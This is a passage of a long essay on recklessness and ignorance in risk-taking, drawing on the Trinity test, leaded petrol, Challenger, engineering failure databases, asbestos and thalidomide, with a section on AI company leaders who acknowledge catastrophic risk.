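Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction was very low. The project's scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, took the question to the physicist Arthur Compton. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton later recalled that the two men decided more experiments were needed to rule out a chain reaction. Yet when the physicists tested the first bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

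Edward Teller, who had raised the fear, and two colleagues wrote up the calculation only in 1946. Where they didn't know something, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei fused far more readily than was likely. Even so, they calculated that energy would escape faster than fusion produced it at every temperature they considered. But the margin shrank at very high temperatures, and they thought further work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and they lacked good measurements. In the early 1950s, researchers at Oak Ridge built an accelerator that could make the measurements and found that fusion was less likely than Teller had assumed.

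The physicists knew of the risk but disagreed about its size. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck interviewed Compton about his decision to approve the test. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the figure from Buck's article as three in a million, which is nine times as high. Bethe rejected any such figure, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

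About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a one in three million chance of killing them all equals about 770 expected deaths, and a three in a million chance equals about 6,900. The Second World War killed roughly 27,000 people on an average day. A physicist who counted only expected deaths, and thought the bomb would shorten the war by a day, could therefore have accepted either risk. Someone who thought ending humanity would be far worse than the deaths alone might have refused both. Compton told Buck that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind, but he approved the test because he thought the risk was small enough.

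His comparison was also out of date by the time of the test. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so the physicists no longer had to fear a Nazi bomb. They could still hope to end the war with Japan sooner, but that was a different justification, and a weaker one for anyone who had joined the project to stop Hitler.

If Bethe was right, there was no risk to disregard. But even good physicists could make serious mistakes in their calculations. Before a 1954 test at Bikini Atoll, they expected the bomb to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Suppose 1 in 1,000 calculations like Bethe's contains a serious error, and that the chance of ignition after such an error would be 1 in 100. The total risk is then 1 in 100,000, or 30 times the lower of Compton's figures.

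Compton and Oppenheimer were probably not reckless, because they took the worry seriously and Bethe's reasons for dismissing it were sound. But the test went ahead without the further experiments they thought necessary. They and their colleagues also decided whether the risk was justified without asking any of the other people who would have died if they had been wrong.

### Avoiding free information

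In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment that made wilful ignorance easy to observe. Each volunteer chose between two options, A and B, which decided how much money the volunteer and a stranger received. A always gave the volunteer $6 and B always gave $5, but there were two versions of the stranger's payments:

| Option | Volunteer gets | Stranger gets if their interests conflict | Stranger gets if their interests match |
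|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Some volunteers knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, and 74 per cent of them chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other volunteers knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button for free to find out which applied, but about half didn't. When the interests did conflict, only 37 per cent of this group chose B, and everybody who had stayed ignorant chose A.

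Perhaps the volunteers couldn't be bothered to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this by giving people two folders to choose between, so that looking took no more effort than not looking. Even so, 53 per cent chose not to look, and the share choosing the fair option fell from 78 to 22 per cent. Only 27 people made these choices, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern was the same.

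The usual effect is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40 per cent of people avoided information that was easy to get, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. That drop is less than half the one in the original experiment, but still large given how little effort it took to get the information.

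By the narrow test in the first section, ignorance caused much of this harm, because people who were shown the facts were kinder to the stranger. But research would not have helped, since people could already get the answer with one click. The remedy is to show people the information before they choose, or to hold them responsible for what they would have seen if they had looked.

Companies can have stronger reasons not to look for dangers in their products. If a company's study finds one, victims' lawyers can use the study in court to show that the company knew. A company that expects bad news may therefore not do the study. This is both wilful ignorance and a response to poor incentives, and lawmakers can weaken the incentive by making companies pay the same damages whether or not they knew of the danger.

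### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

A company can also keep other people ignorant. *Manufactured doubt* is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or prolongs in other people. The history of leaded petrol shows how an interested party can do this while appearing to ask only for better evidence.

In 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel explodes too early or unevenly. Alcohol also reduced knocking, but General Motors could patent the use of lead and not the use of alcohol. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and tetraethyl lead was especially dangerous because it passes through the skin. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey became delirious and died, and more than 30 others fell ill.

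Nobody had measured how small amounts of lead from exhaust pipes would affect the public over many years. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, also opposed leaded petrol.

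The makers suspended sales while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. In January 1926, the committee found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that its study had been short, that longer use might do harm it couldn't yet detect, and that research should continue at public expense. The government left most of that research to the industry.

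General Motors had already paid for a study by the US Bureau of Mines, under an agreement that let the company approve the results before publication. For the next four decades, the leading authority on lead was Robert Kehoe, a medical adviser to Ethyl, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive. Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont had also paid for the laboratory he ran at the University of Cincinnati.

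Kehoe found lead in people who had never worked with it and concluded that some lead in the body was natural. He argued that people excreted lead about as fast as they absorbed it, and that it did no harm below a certain level in the blood. His early evidence was seriously flawed because he had compared workers who handled leaded fuel with others at the same plant who didn't. He found lead in both groups, which could mean either that it was natural or that the whole plant was contaminated.

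Kehoe's standard of proof protected leaded petrol even when the evidence was poor. He said the industry would give it up if anyone showed that it was actually harming the public, but that opinions about what might happen were not enough. The makers could therefore keep selling it without proving it was safe, and critics had to prove harm to stop them. The companies also controlled most of the money and data that critics would have needed.

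A calculation with invented numbers shows the flaw in this standard. Suppose a product has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, and a short study has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting the harm if it exists. If the study finds nothing, the chance that the product is harmful falls only to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44 per cent. Under Kehoe's standard, the makers keep selling it. They also have little reason to pay for a better study, because they can already sell the product and a better study might find harm.

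The best challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had been measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth. In 1965, he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had taken a polluted population as his measure of normal. American regulators began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between the late 1970s and about 1990, mostly because petrol contained less lead.

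Some of the ignorance in 1925 was real, since nobody could have reliably estimated the harm. But Henderson had described the danger well enough to justify independent research, and the industry had no reason to want it. Kehoe may have believed what he said, and if so, he helped to prolong the doubt without being dishonest. The agreement with the Bureau of Mines is better evidence of intent, because a company that only wants to know the truth has no need to approve the results.

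### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and on that cold morning one joint leaked hot gas. People still disagree about whether NASA's managers gambled, slowly got used to the danger, or made an honest mistake.

The best evidence that the launch was a gamble comes from the night before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, and the forecast was far colder. After NASA's managers objected, Thiokol's managers met privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its advice. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a memo six months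 earlier that a failed joint could kill the crew.

But recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the managers sincerely believed their figure, they weren't consciously disregarding a substantial risk, although they may have been negligent in believing it.

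*NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA could have come to see damaged O-rings as safe, through a process called the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA accepted one unexpected problem with the O-rings, then accepted more, until flying with damaged ones became routine. Each safe return made the damage seem tolerable, but the safe returns were weak evidence. If every launch had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99^24, or about 79 per cent. NASA had flown 24 times before Challenger, so its record was consistent with the engineers' estimate of 1 per cent.

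The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation, because much the same thing happened with a different part. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat this as an acceptable risk. When a large piece hit Columbia's wing, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth. Shields points out in *The Epistemic Value of Cautionary Tales* that a single senior manager could have insisted on checking the damage first. The managers' refusal looks like wilful ignorance, but if they had come to believe that foam was harmless, they may not have suspected that there was anything to avoid learning.

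The same drift can happen without anybody overruling an engineer. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, describes the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000. A screw turning inside a nut moved part of the aircraft's tail, and the nut's thread wore away. The manufacturer originally recommended greasing the screw and nut every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours, then 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and finally about 2,550. Dekker argues that every extension made sense to the people who approved it and broke no rule. The total increase was about eightfold, but someone who compared each interval only with the previous one would have seen much smaller increases.

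Downer's idea of an epistemic accident suggests the third reading, an honest error about how the joints worked. The engineers suspected that cold made the O-rings fail, but they couldn't prove it, and one of the worst leaks had happened on a warm day, so the managers could reasonably say the evidence was unclear.

However, the evidence was clearer than they thought. Thiokol's engineers had concentrated on the flights with damaged O-rings and left out the undamaged ones. All four launches below 65 degrees Fahrenheit had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The existing flight records were enough to show this pattern, so the ignorance was local. NASA also had poor grounds for trusting the joints, because the O-rings were not supposed to erode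 at all and had been eroding since 1981.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the launch better than the last night, because that night people who knew the boosters told the managers directly that this launch was different from the others. Vaughan argued in her 1996 book on the accident that the managers followed NASA's rules that night. That suggests they were not rogues, but people can follow every rule and still disregard a risk they have just heard about. Whether the managers were reckless depends on how seriously they took the warning, which nobody can now know for sure.

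### How honest error can look like recklessness

A project may go ahead because one person misjudged it, even though almost everyone else judged it correctly. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people can each carry out a project alone and the harm falls on everyone.

Suppose ten laboratories can each release an altered virus that is in fact too dangerous to release. Each studies it honestly and independently but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one releases the virus. If only one does, it looks reckless because the other nine held back, but it may have been no more careless than they were.

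If release required six of the ten laboratories to vote for it, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 in 6,800. These figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, and a vote would give no protection if they all relied on the same faulty test.

Honest error is a poor excuse once a laboratory knows what the others have concluded. Suppose it initially considers the virus equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and every laboratory is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each verdict changes the odds by a factor of nine. If one laboratory finds the virus safe and nine find it dangerous, the odds that it is dangerous are 9^8 to 1, or about 43 million to 1. Real laboratories share some of their mistakes, so the true odds would be less extreme, but a laboratory would still need a very good reason to ignore nine contrary verdicts.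 Sharing results before acting therefore prevents some accidents and shows which laboratories are reckless.

The curse also applies to starting companies. If the people who think a technology is too dangerous stay out, the founders will tend to be the people most optimistic about it, even if nobody is dishonest or unusually reckless.

### AI leaders who think their work might kill everyone

Some people who lead AI companies have said that the technology might kill everyone. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collect several examples in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction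 within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean extinction, at perhaps 10 to 25 per cent.

These figures are guesses, but taken at face value they easily meet the requirement that the risk be substantial. Yudkowsky and Soares note that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. Amodei's lower figure, which is for a danger to civilisation, is 10,000 times as high.

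It is harder to say whether the leaders are aware of the risk in the way the Code requires. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish people who convince themselves that something dangerous is safe from people who admit the danger and carry on. They put Midgley in the first group because he insisted that his lead was safe and poisoned himself with it. They also put the statistician Ronald Fisher there, a smoker who questioned the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. AI leaders who give high estimates of the danger don't fit this description.

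Yet Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many of these leaders don't fully believe what they say. A leader may accept an argument in the abstract, and repeat it because it sounds visionary, without imagining the deaths of people he knows. He would then be only partly aware of the risk, and the Code's definition doesn't clearly cover someone who calls an act dangerous but never thinks through what might happen. But it would be odd to excuse him for that, because he has heard the warning and could think about it at any time.

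People can also get used to a risk, as they did at NASA. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of anaesthetists, whose patients died at a fairly constant rate for more than two decades from the 1950s. The rate later fell by a factor of about 100, after anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring standards. According to an account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, anaesthetists had plenty of information but had got used to a death rate that compared well with the rest of medicine. AI researchers who regularly hear colleagues give a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe may likewise stop finding the figure shocking. However, anaesthetists were able to learn from the deaths and improve, which nobody could do after human extinction.

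The remaining question is whether the risk is justified. A surgeon can justify a risky operation by the patient's chance of recovery, but he needs to believe that there is no safer option, and he normally asks the patient. The leader of an AI company may likewise point to the diseases that AI could cure, but the company imposes the risk on everybody, including people who would rather wait. A few people make a more extreme argument. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs replaced humans. Such a view can't justify the risk under the Code, because jurors compare the defendant with a law-abiding person and don't have to accept the defendant's values.

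Many leaders defend themselves by saying that others would build the technology anyway. Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had held back until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

Taken literally, this means his taking part makes no difference. That is a poor excuse, for the same reason that the but-for test fails when causes overlap. If five companies would each build something disastrous, each can truthfully say that stopping alone wouldn't prevent the disaster. And if joining makes no difference to the danger, it doesn't reduce the danger either, so the leader needs some other reason to join, such as money or curiosity.

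A better version of the defence is that a careful company makes disaster less likely by developing the technology before a careless one does. Suppose four companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A fifth enters with an equal chance of winning, but would have only a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it won. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 18 per cent (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10), so entering is justified on these numbers.

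But the other companies may take less care because they have a new rival, as in some of the race models. If the risk from each of them rises above 22.5 per cent, the careful company's entry makes everyone less safe. The founder also has to be right that his own company is safer, which is hard for him to judge because he wants to enter and is probably among the more optimistic of the people who considered it.

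The history of the AI industry gives some reason to doubt that founding a more careful company makes the industry safer. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to put more weight on safety, and Musk later started xAI as a rival to both. The founders may each have been right that their company would be more careful than the one they distrusted, but together they added serious competitors and drew more money and talent into the race. The industry may still be safer than it would have been without them, since some of these companies have done safety research that others can use, but nobody has measured the net effect.

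It is easier to check whether leaders act as if they believe their own defence. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that researchers who now say China would otherwise get there first didn't give that reason when OpenAI began. They argue that anyone who thought both outcomes were terrible would at least suggest an international treaty. This seems right, because a leader who builds AI only because others would should want a halt that binds everyone. A leader who campaigns for such limits, and accepts them for his own company, has a much better claim to the defence than one who opposes them.

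## What records of past failures and hazards show

To learn how often each cause is to blame, researchers have to collect many failures, including dull ones, and sort them by cause. Famous cases such as Challenger and leaded petrol are not enough, because people retell them for the lessons they teach. Structural engineers have compiled such collections several times, partly because a collapsed building leaves wreckage to study and an owner who wants to know who should pay.

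### Counts of engineering failures

The American engineer George Sowers (1993), in *Human Factors in Civil and Geotechnical Engineering Failures*, sorted about 500 failures, most of them from his own investigations. He traced them to the absence, ignorance or rejection of the technology of the day:

| Sowers's cause | What it means | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Nobody had the technology that would have prevented the failure | 12% |
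| Ignorance | The technology existed, but the people responsible didn't know of it | 33% |
| Rejection | They could have used the technology and chose not to | 55% |

Only the failures classed as "absence" reflect collective ignorance, because the knowledge needed to prevent them did not yet exist. On these figures, new research could have prevented about one failure in eight, and engineers who kept up with their own field could have prevented another third. In more than half the cases, the right method was available and someone rejected it.

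Sowers's three categories don't separate poor incentives from recklessness. An engineer who skips a soil test to save his client money, one who trusts his own judgement too much and one who knowingly takes the risk would all count under rejection. Sowers's remedies included resisting "the unbalanced pressures that thwart good engineering", which suggests that he had often seen poor incentives at work.

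In the 1970s, the Swiss engineers Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider studied 800 cases of damage to structures. For 723 of them they recorded how the designers and builders had treated the danger that later did the damage. Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007), in *Design of Safe Timber Structures*, give the results:

| How people had treated the danger | Share of 723 cases |
|---|---|
| Did not consider it | 26% |
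| Considered it incorrectly | 26% |
| Considered it insufficiently | 16% |
| Considered it and accepted the risk | 22% |
| Not known | 10% |

The last line covers cases where Matousek and Schneider couldn't tell how people had treated the danger. It is not the share of dangers that were objectively unknown, meaning that nobody anywhere had recognised them. Those would probably appear in the top line, alongside dangers that any textbook covers, so this breakdown gives no separate figure for collective ignorance.

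The 22 per cent who accepted the risk had seen the danger, so ignorance of it can't explain those failures, although some people may have misjudged how big it was. Many may also have been right to accept it. About half of all cases in the survey cost less than 20,000 Swiss francs, and a builder can sensibly accept a small chance of a cheap repair.

Frühwald and colleagues studied timber buildings, and their examples show how ordinary the mistakes can be. The roof of a Danish cycling arena fell in January 2003 with no snow on it, because the designers had made several errors in their structural analysis. Within about a month of that, four roof trusses fell in a Finnish exhibition hall two weeks after it opened, under about a quarter of the snow load that the Finnish code required them to bear. The failure began at a joint where the builders had fitted only 7 of 33 steel dowels. An ice rink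 at Bad Reichenhall in Germany also collapsed, killing people. The glue in its roof beams could not withstand damp air, the roof had often leaked, and the structural calculations contained errors.

The engineer Dov Kaminetzky concluded from surveys like these that all structural failures are human errors, which he divided into errors of knowledge (ignorance), performance (carelessness) and intent (greed). He thought training would cure only errors of knowledge. Closer supervision could help with all three kinds, but the control systems often don't work as intended.

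Terwel, Boot and Nelisse (2014), in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, compared three Dutch databases of structural failures, with 741 cases in total. One drew on a building-trade newspaper, one on confidential reports from engineers and building inspectors, and one on arbitration awards in construction disputes. They attributed about 90 per cent of failures to human error.

This figure depends on what counts as an error. Terwel and colleagues quote a broad definition, under which any plan that fails to achieve its aim is an error, and even Downer's epistemic accidents would qualify. They also quote a narrower one, under which a person errs by doing worse than a competent colleague would have done at the same place and time. They used the narrower definition when they classified some cases as *force majeure*, meaning events beyond anyone's control.

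Those cases are the most likely place to find collective ignorance. Some involved swimming pools where designers had specified a stainless steel that corrodes in pool air, when few people in the trade knew it was unsuitable. Others involved heavier loads than anyone could reasonably have expected. In the newspaper collection, *force majeure* and "other" together made up 17 per cent of the cases with a known type of error, or about 46 cases. The share due to collective ignorance must be smaller, because that figure also includes events such as snowstorms.

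Even swimming pool ceiling collapses are doubtful examples of harm caused by ignorance. In 1985, a concrete ceiling hanging from stainless steel rods fell on swimmers at Uster in Switzerland and killed 12 people. Investigators found that corrosion had cracked the steel. A designer who chose the same steel in 1980 had a good excuse, but the owner of an old pool who had still not checked the ceiling in 2000 had a much weaker one, because the risk had been published by then.

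The Irish engineer Ian Duckenfield (2016), in *A Review of Structural Failures in Ireland*, described 32 failures and found no new type among them; existing theory could explain every one. If collective ignorance had caused 12 per cent of Irish failures, in line with Sowers's figure, the chance of finding none in a random 32 would be 0.88^32, or under 2 per cent. Duckenfield's cases weren't random, since he chose ones with good technical records and interesting lessons. But looking for interesting lessons should have turned up new types of failure if there were any. He also noted that Irish structures tend to be smaller than those abroad and use fewer new techniques, which probably explains the lack of new types better than his choice of cases does.

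### What the Dutch collapses had in common

If nearly all failures come from known dangers, it matters why people repeat the same mistakes. In April 2003, five balconies fell off a new apartment building in Maastricht and killed two people. The designers had moved a supporting column for appearance, so that it stood on a small concrete ridge, and somebody had made the lowest slab thinner to save money. The builders noticed cracks during construction and added an inadequate steel support. A criminal court fined the chief engineer €22,500 for not checking the ridge properly or investigating further after the cracks appeared.

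Any structural engineer could have calculated the load on that ridge. Money explains the thinner slab, but the engineer apparently had nothing to gain from leaving the ridge unchecked. Several firms shared the work, so each could easily assume that another had done the calculation.

In 2011, part of a football stadium roof in Enschede fell during construction and killed two workers. The builders, on a tight schedule, had removed temporary bracing and loaded the roof before essential connecting bars were in place. The same firms had built an earlier extension together without trouble, and the Dutch Safety Board found that they trusted each other too much to check each other's work. It doubted whether the industry was learning from its failures.

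For *Structural Safety* (2014), Terwel surveyed Dutch engineers and builders about successful and unsuccessful projects. He concluded that communication, risk management, checking, clear responsibilities, safety culture and knowledge sharing most needed attention. He also thought that a focus on low prices and short schedules, and the limited liability of design advisers, made Dutch buildings less safe. Most of the remedies he considered had already appeared in Dutch publications, but the industry had not properly adopted them. Hatamura made a similar complaint about Japanese businesses that compile records of their failures but don't read them.

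### Why these counts may mislead about new technologies

Collective ignorance should be rarer in an old field than in a new one, and engineers have been building with soil, concrete, steel and timber for generations. Its low share in these counts is therefore weak evidence that it is also rare with a material or machine that is ten years old.

The source of the cases also affects which causes appear in them. Terwel and colleagues say that Matousek and Schneider's 800 cases came from insurance companies. Insurers know about damage that somebody has claimed for, so a danger that takes 30 years to appear will be missing. Arbitrators see failures where one firm blames another, and a firm has less reason to bring a case if it thinks that nobody could have known. Frühwald and colleagues warn that the people involved often have strong reasons to conceal what happened, and concealment may hide greed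 and carelessness more than honest ignorance. The samples may therefore overstate or understate the share of failures caused by ignorance.

Hindsight bias may also lead investigators to see neglect where there was honest ignorance. Sowers made most of his judgements alone and about his own investigations, so others can't easily check how he distinguished neglect from ignorance.

Sowers's three shares also add up to 100 per cent, so he gave each failure only one cause, which forces a choice when causes overlap. Frühwald and colleagues list two other surveys, of the stage at which errors occurred, that allowed more than one answer per failure, and their totals were 104 and 108 per cent. Allowing more than one cause might have raised Sowers's share for absence, because an engineer can reject one known precaution while nobody understands another part of the problem.

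The counts give every failure equal weight. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 failures, 12 come from dangers nobody knew about and cost £10 million each, while the other 88 cost £500,000 each. Those 12 would account for £120 million of the £164 million in damage, or 73 per cent. Familiar mistakes can be just as expensive, but people have had a chance to limit the damage from dangers they know about. For a new technology, the rare large failure may matter most.

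The records also lack a comparison with structures that didn't fail. Terwel and colleagues found that only about 15 per cent of the newspaper cases involved unusual designs, and concluded that a design needn't be complex to fail. That is true, but if only 3 per cent of all structures had unusual designs, those structures would be nearly six times as likely to fail as ordinary ones. At least 168 of the same 401 cases showed physical signs such as cracks beforehand. But healthy buildings also crack, and nobody knows how many showed the same signs and stayed up.

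### Familiar bridges in unfamiliar sizes

The British engineer Paul Sibly took a different approach in his doctoral thesis of 1977, and published the results with his supervisor, A. C. Walker. Instead of counting failures, he looked at how a type of bridge had developed before one of them fell. Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), retells the four cases:

| Bridge | What was familiar | What was new or larger | What the engineers got wrong |
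|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron beams strengthened with wrought iron | The longest of its type, at almost 100 feet | How the two kinds of iron worked together |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Iron trusses, none longer than usual | The longest bridge in the world overall | The force of the wind, perhaps five times what they assumed |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | The cantilever | The longest span of its type, at 1,800 feet | How much care a structure of that size needed |
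| Tacoma Narrows, US, 1940 | The suspension bridge | A very narrow, slender roadway | How wind can set such a roadway moving |

Sibly found that success repeatedly made engineers bolder. They made spans longer and roadways thinner, trusted their calculations more and left smaller margins of safety, until something that had never mattered in smaller bridges made one collapse. The inspector who passed the Dee bridge disliked the design but practically admitted that he had approved it because so many like it were standing. Those bridges were shorter, so their record was weak evidence that the Dee bridge was safe.

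This is good evidence that familiar methods can become dangerous in new conditions, as also happened with the Aloha aircraft. It doesn't show how often they do, because Sibly set out to study failures of this kind. The failures are also less clearly due to ignorance than the table suggests. The president of the Tay Bridge inquiry called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained". At Quebec, where 75 workers died, the consulting engineer never visited the site, and the chief designer lacked field experience that would have helped him interpret the warning signs.

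The Tacoma Narrows collapse comes closest to a case of collective ignorance, because bridge designers at the time didn't account for the motion that destroyed the bridge. But several other slender bridges had started moving unexpectedly in the late 1930s, and wind had wrecked suspension bridges a century earlier. The nineteenth-century engineer John Roebling had studied those earlier failures and added diagonal cables to limit movement. His successors decided the cables were unnecessary and left them out. They may not have understood why a bridge would move so violently, but their profession had once known a way to prevent it.

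Sibly and Walker noticed that the collapses came about 30 years apart. The pattern seemed to continue with steel box-girder bridges, which had developed rapidly in the 1960s. Two fell during construction in 1970, killing 4 people in Wales and 35 in Melbourne, according to Firth's *Learning from history*. Petroski then speculated that another major failure was due around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the roadway.

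No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. Petroski instead counted two new footbridges as failures, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London, which closed within days of opening because they swayed. This is a very loose use of the word "failure", since both bridges stayed up and engineers fixed the Millennium Bridge with a retrofit. Five events are too few to establish a cycle, especially if the forecaster can decide afterwards what counts as a failure.

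The footbridges are more useful as an example of how testing can fail to reveal a danger. A walker pushes a bridge sideways half as often as downwards. When these bridges began to move sideways, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the movement worse. The builders of the Solferino had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat chosen to reveal such problems, and it still swayed on opening day. Crowds had made larger bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987, but footbridge designers mostly regarded those as oddities. Designers throughout the trade were therefore relying on a wrong assumption when the evidence against it was already public.

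### Late lessons from early warnings

People notice when a bridge falls, but they may breathe or swallow a harmful substance for decades before anyone connects it with their illness. Records of chemicals and medicines can therefore show dangers that the counts of engineering failures leave out. The European Environment Agency published the best-known collection, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001 with 14 case studies, and a second volume with 20 more in 2013.

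For the 2001 volume, the editors chose hazards that people understood well enough by then to judge how governments had handled them. They asked the writer of each case to find the first credible warnings, describe what people did about them and work out the costs. The gaps vary enormously:

| Hazard | Early warning | Later action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, a British inspector reports lung damage | 1931, British rules on factory dust | 33 years |
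| Asbestos | 1898, the same report | 1999, European Union agrees a full ban | 101 years |
| DES, a synthetic hormone doctors gave in pregnancy | 1938, tumours in mice | 1971, US regulator warns against this use | 33 years |
| Antibiotics that make farm animals grow faster | 1969, a British committee warns of resistant bacteria | 1999, European ban on several of them | 30 years |
| CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans | 1974, chemists predict damage to the ozone layer | 1987, the Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
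| TBT, a paint that keeps ships' hulls clean | Mid-1970s, French oysters fail to breed | 1982, French ban on its use on small boats | About 6 years |

The two lines for asbestos show how much the gap depends on what counts as action, but it depends just as much on what counts as a warning. Tumours in mice in 1938 were a reason to study DES further, but they didn't prove that it harmed people. More damning evidence came in 1953, when a trial found that DES did not prevent miscarriages, which was the main reason for prescribing it to pregnant women. Many doctors kept prescribing it anyway, until researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the patients' daughters.

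### Asbestos, thalidomide and CFCs

Asbestos kept harming people long after its dangers were understood. Because it doesn't burn, manufacturers put it into insulation, brakes and building boards. In 1930, British government investigators reported that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined had scarred lungs, and that the risk rose steeply with years in the trade. The rules that followed covered factories but not the builders and shipyard workers who used the products.

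Some of the danger was still unknown. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960, doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs. Some of the patients had lived near the mines but never worked in them. But these discoveries strengthened a case for control that already existed. World asbestos production didn't peak until the late 1970s, nearly half a century after the British report.

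Incentives explain much of the delay. Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, so the managers who saved money on dust control had often retired before the workers fell ill. Some companies also concealed the danger. In 1935, Sumner Simpson, the president of an American manufacturer, wrote to a lawyer at another that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, sought bankruptcy protection in 1982 because of the claims against it.

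The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate in the 2001 volume, a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 deaths and illnesses that the government expected between 1969 and 2030, or nearly two-thirds. The earlier ban could have been based on what scientists already knew. The estimate depends on safer substitutes having been available. Asbestos also prevented fires, but that benefit hardly justified exposing workers to the dust.

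Better testing might have revealed the danger of thalidomide. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It harmed about 10,000 babies, many of whom were born with shortened limbs or died soon after birth. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company in November 1961, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks.

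Grünenthal had tested thalidomide on animals, but not on pregnant ones. Some other companies were already testing new medicines on pregnant animals, though no law required it. Such tests might still have missed the danger, because thalidomide doesn't readily cause deformities in rats or mice. Rabbits are more sensitive, and a researcher at the British distributor produced deformed rabbits within months of the drug's withdrawal. A few months of testing could therefore have revealed the danger, but only in a sensitive species.

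The ignorance about birth defects was therefore collective, and it would have been easy to remedy. Grünenthal's response to reports of nerve damage is harder to excuse. By 1959, doctors were telling the company that some patients had suffered such damage, and it went on promoting the drug as safe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration held up approval because she found the safety evidence poor. She had read about the nerve damage and wanted to know what the drug did in pregnancy. She could ask for better evidence without knowing that thalidomide caused birth defects. Although doctors had received samples for trials, only 17 American children are known to have suffered the defects.

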